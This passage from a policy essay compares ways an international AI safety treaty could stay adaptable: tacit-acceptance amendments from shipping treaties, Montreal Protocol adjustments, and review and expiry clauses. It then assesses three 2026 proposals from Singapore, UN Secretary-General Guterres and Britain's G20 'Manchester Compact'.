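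Founders sometimes rewrite a body's rules to attract the states that stayed out. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention put seabed mining under an international authority, on terms that several rich countries refused. A 1994 agreement changed those terms. Germany and Britain then joined, but the United States still hasn't.

The Paris Call on AI safety seems to be growing in stages. Two weeks after its launch, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Macron also argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to access markets. That would give latecomers a reason to join, but also to resent the founders. At the same summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained that small states often get no say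 in the rules that affect them.

The bigger difficulty with staged membership is that starting with the most committed states leaves the United States and China until last, and a limit on AI training would do little without them. Staged membership looks more promising for test methods and incident reports, which are useful even among a few countries.

### Changes that take effect unless states object

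Technical rules usually go in an annex, which experts can revise without reopening the whole treaty. In civil aviation, for example, government and industry experts draft the safety standards, and the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts them by a two-thirds vote. Governments that can't comply must report how their own rules differ.

A treaty still needs a way to make the revised annex binding. Under older shipping treaties, an amendment usually took effect only after two-thirds of the members had accepted it. IMO's *Conventions* notes that this was often more acceptances than the treaty had needed to take effect. Governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 Safety of Life at Sea Convention from 1966 to 1973, but none received enough acceptances to become binding.

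The 1974 version of the convention introduced "tacit acceptance", which counts silence as agreement:

1. Members adopt a change to a technical annex by a two-thirds vote of those present and voting.
2. They set a deadline for objections. The default is two years, and the minimum is one.
3. The change fails if more than a third of the members object by then, or if the objectors own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
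4. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the deadline, except for states that have objected.

With the shortest deadline, the process takes 18 months from the date members receive the text. IMO says amendments generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. The organisation's founding convention has no such shortcut. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization* records one set that governments adopted in November 1993 but that took effect only in November 2002. Those amendments did little more than enlarge the council from 32 seats to 40.

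Details vary between shipping treaties. One annex clause quoted in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* gives governments 12 months to object to a change, which takes effect after 15 months unless a third of the members object. The change doesn't bind governments that reject it.

Tacit acceptance helps only after members have adopted a change, so it couldn't save the shipping climate plan. The United States, which opposed the plan, still wanted to switch to explicit acceptance at the October 2025 session. Under that procedure, every government that stayed silent would have counted against the plan.

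The procedure also has a drawback for small governments. The ministry with four AI specialists could miss a deadline and be bound by a rule that nobody there has read. Parliaments lose some control too, because they approve the treaty once and may never vote on the changes.

### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The Montreal Protocol has an even faster procedure, called an adjustment, which members can use to tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already controls. A government must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting. Members first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.

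A decision to adjust the treaty binds every member, normally six months after the official notice. No government has to ratify it and none can opt out, so a state that can't accept an adjustment has to leave the treaty. Members can vote if they don't reach consensus, but in practice they have made adjustments by consensus.

The original protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. An adjustment in 1990 changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 brought the deadline forward to 1996. In 2007 members adjusted the protocol again to phase out HCFCs sooner. These were the less harmful chemicals that had replaced many CFCs.

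An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol can't add a new chemical to its list of controlled chemicals. That takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Members used both procedures at their London meeting in June 1990. The adjustments took effect in March 1991, but the amendment, which added several chemicals, didn't take effect until August 1992. HFCs weren't on the list, so governments later needed the Kigali Amendment to add them.

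| | Ordinary amendment of the IMO's founding convention | Tacit acceptance (ship safety annexes) | Montreal adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed after adoption | Acceptance by two-thirds of members | Too few objections by the deadline | Nothing |
| Typical time | 9 years for the 1993 changes | 18–24 months | 6–9 months |
| Whom it binds | All members | All except objectors | All members |
| Main limit | Slow even for minor changes | Technical annexes only | Chemicals already on the list |

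An AI treaty could put its training thresholds in an annex of this kind. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cited, a new threshold that took 18 months to take effect would by then be about five times as high as it should be (3^1.5 ≈ 5.2). One that took eight months would be about twice as high as it should be.

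In AI, however, these safeguards for big states could give one or two countries a veto. If states with half of the world's AI computing power could block a change, as shipowning states can with tonnage, the United States could do so alone, because it has well over half. Under Montreal's double majority, if the United States and China made up one of the two groups, each would have a veto, because a majority of that group would require both of them.

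Those vetoes might be worth accepting to get the two governments to join. But they would limit the fast procedure to changes that both already wanted.

### Review and expiry dates

A review clause requires members to reconsider a treaty on a fixed schedule. A sunset clause ends the treaty unless members renew it. To keep a central body from becoming brittle, Cihon and colleagues recommend both kinds of clause, regular renegotiation, and rules based on broad principles. They say these approaches have often worked, but they give little evidence for this.

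The Montreal Protocol is evidence that scheduled reviews can work. Since 1990, its members have had to assess their controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. This worked well partly because members could respond quickly to worrying findings by adjusting the controls. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also has a review conference every five years, but those of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document. A review may accomplish little if members need consensus to act on it.

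Expiry dates give dissatisfied members more influence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, so in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. States without nuclear weapons used the occasion to win promises on disarmament and a stronger review process. They then agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely and could no longer threaten to let it lapse.

A useful agreement with an expiry date can end just because relations are bad when that date arrives. New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. The two governments extended it in 2021, days before it was due to expire. It expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

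For AI, it seems sensible to put an expiry date on a test or threshold, since these will go out of date anyway. An expiry date on the right to inspect data centres would be much riskier, because a government with something to hide could wait for the right to lapse.

### Why a UN advisory body held back in 2024

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a United Nations advisory body, considered a full international AI agency but did not recommend one. It found that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It suggested a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a small office in the UN Secretariat to connect existing efforts. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue with the support of all member states, according to UN News (2025).

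The advisory body also thought the nuclear comparison had limits. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and it expected neither to be true of AI weapons. Aviation was also an imperfect model, because civilian aircraft are easy to distinguish from military ones. The advisory body was more positive about two financial bodies that work without treaties. One, the Financial Action Task Force, sets standards against money laundering and has governments review each other. Countries and companies that ignore the standards damage their reputations.

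Still, the advisory body expected its answer to change if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Possible triggers included the prospect of uncontrollable AI systems, systems that nobody could trace to an owner, and signs of superintelligence. An agency might then set safety standards, investigate incidents, check compliance and coordinate emergency responses. The advisory body also warned that waiting for a threat to appear might mean acting too late.

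This reasoning was fair for 2024, when it was more important to get something started. But the suggested triggers didn't oblige any government to act. A treaty could turn them into a review clause, under which the scientific panel would report whether a trigger had occurred and, if it had, members would have to meet within, say, 60 days.

### Three proposals from late 2026

Singapore's idea is closest to the framework model, although it is not a firm proposal. On 26 September, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the UN that states should explore all options, including a framework convention on AI safeguards, as Garekar reported. At the Asia Society, he raised the idea as a question and gave the law of the sea and climate change as examples, according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026).

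The Law of the Sea Convention was a package of more than 300 articles that took nine years to negotiate and another twelve to enter into force. A framework like the climate convention would be much faster to agree on, but its members would still have to negotiate the demanding parts afterwards.

Balakrishnan also said that a new institution might do for AI some of what the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the IAEA do in their fields. Unlike the IAEA, the ITU mainly coordinates technical standards, so the new institution's cost and the depth of its members' commitments would depend on which functions it copied. A framework agreement could start with standards and leave inspection to a separate protocol. The United States and China might well join the framework but refuse the protocol.

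On 23 November, Secretary-General Guterres asked states to discuss common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that can't do this alone, allAfrica reports. He also wants countries to share information about near misses as well as serious incidents, according to Xinhua.

Guterres hasn't specified the legal form of his proposed "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", which could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. Countries could take different approaches but would use comparable evaluations and common terms, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). This flexibility should make joining easier, though a government could use it to avoid the stricter parts. Independent oversight would be the hardest part to agree on, and Guterres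 hasn't said who would do it or what access they would have.

The one-year deadline is plausible for something voluntary, since governments settled the terms of the UN's AI panel and dialogue in about eleven months. A treaty with real oversight would almost certainly take longer. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor would have to keep up the pressure.

Britain's plan starts in a smaller forum. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during the British presidency in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its four aims:

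- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Until then, it's hard to tell how much the compact would require. The announcement mentions no treaty, and G20 declarations are normally political promises.

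The G20's advantage is that the United States and China are both members. But using the G20 reverses the order Downs and colleagues recommend, because the reluctant states would take part from the start and could weaken the text. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, the plan faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

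If the G20 refused, Britain could fall back on a "coalition of the willing", the phrase used in the Greek headline. It already has a modest arrangement with Norway, one of the two governments that launched the September call. In November, Britain and Norway agreed to share their practices for testing AI and look for ways their international initiatives could support each other. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expressly creates no legal rights or obligations. A coalition could begin almost immediately, but without the United States and China.

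### How the proposals compare

Only five of the 18 entries in the table rest on published detail, and those describe the sponsors' aims. Another four are inferred from the type of agreement, for example from how long UN treaties usually take. The remaining nine can't be rated yet. Nobody has published a budget for any of the three plans, though the British plan could rely at first on an existing institute. Resilience depends on rules for amendment, funding and withdrawal, which none of the sponsors has proposed. Depth depends on what developers would have to do and who could check that they did it.

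| | Singapore's framework convention | Guterres's risk framework | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Can't be rated | Can't be rated | Low at first (inferred) |
| Authority | Moderate: a treaty, but perhaps with general duties (inferred) | Can't be rated: legal form unknown | Low: a political promise (inferred) |
| Speed | Slow: needs negotiation and ratification (inferred) | Fast: one-year target (published) | Fast: agreement sought in 2027 (published) |
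| Resilience | Can't be rated | Can't be rated | Can't be rated |
| Depth | Can't be rated | Can't be rated: oversight undefined | Can't be rated: standards still to come |
| Breadth | High: a stake for all states (published) | High: addressed to all UN members (published) | Moderate: G20 members, including the United States and China (published) |
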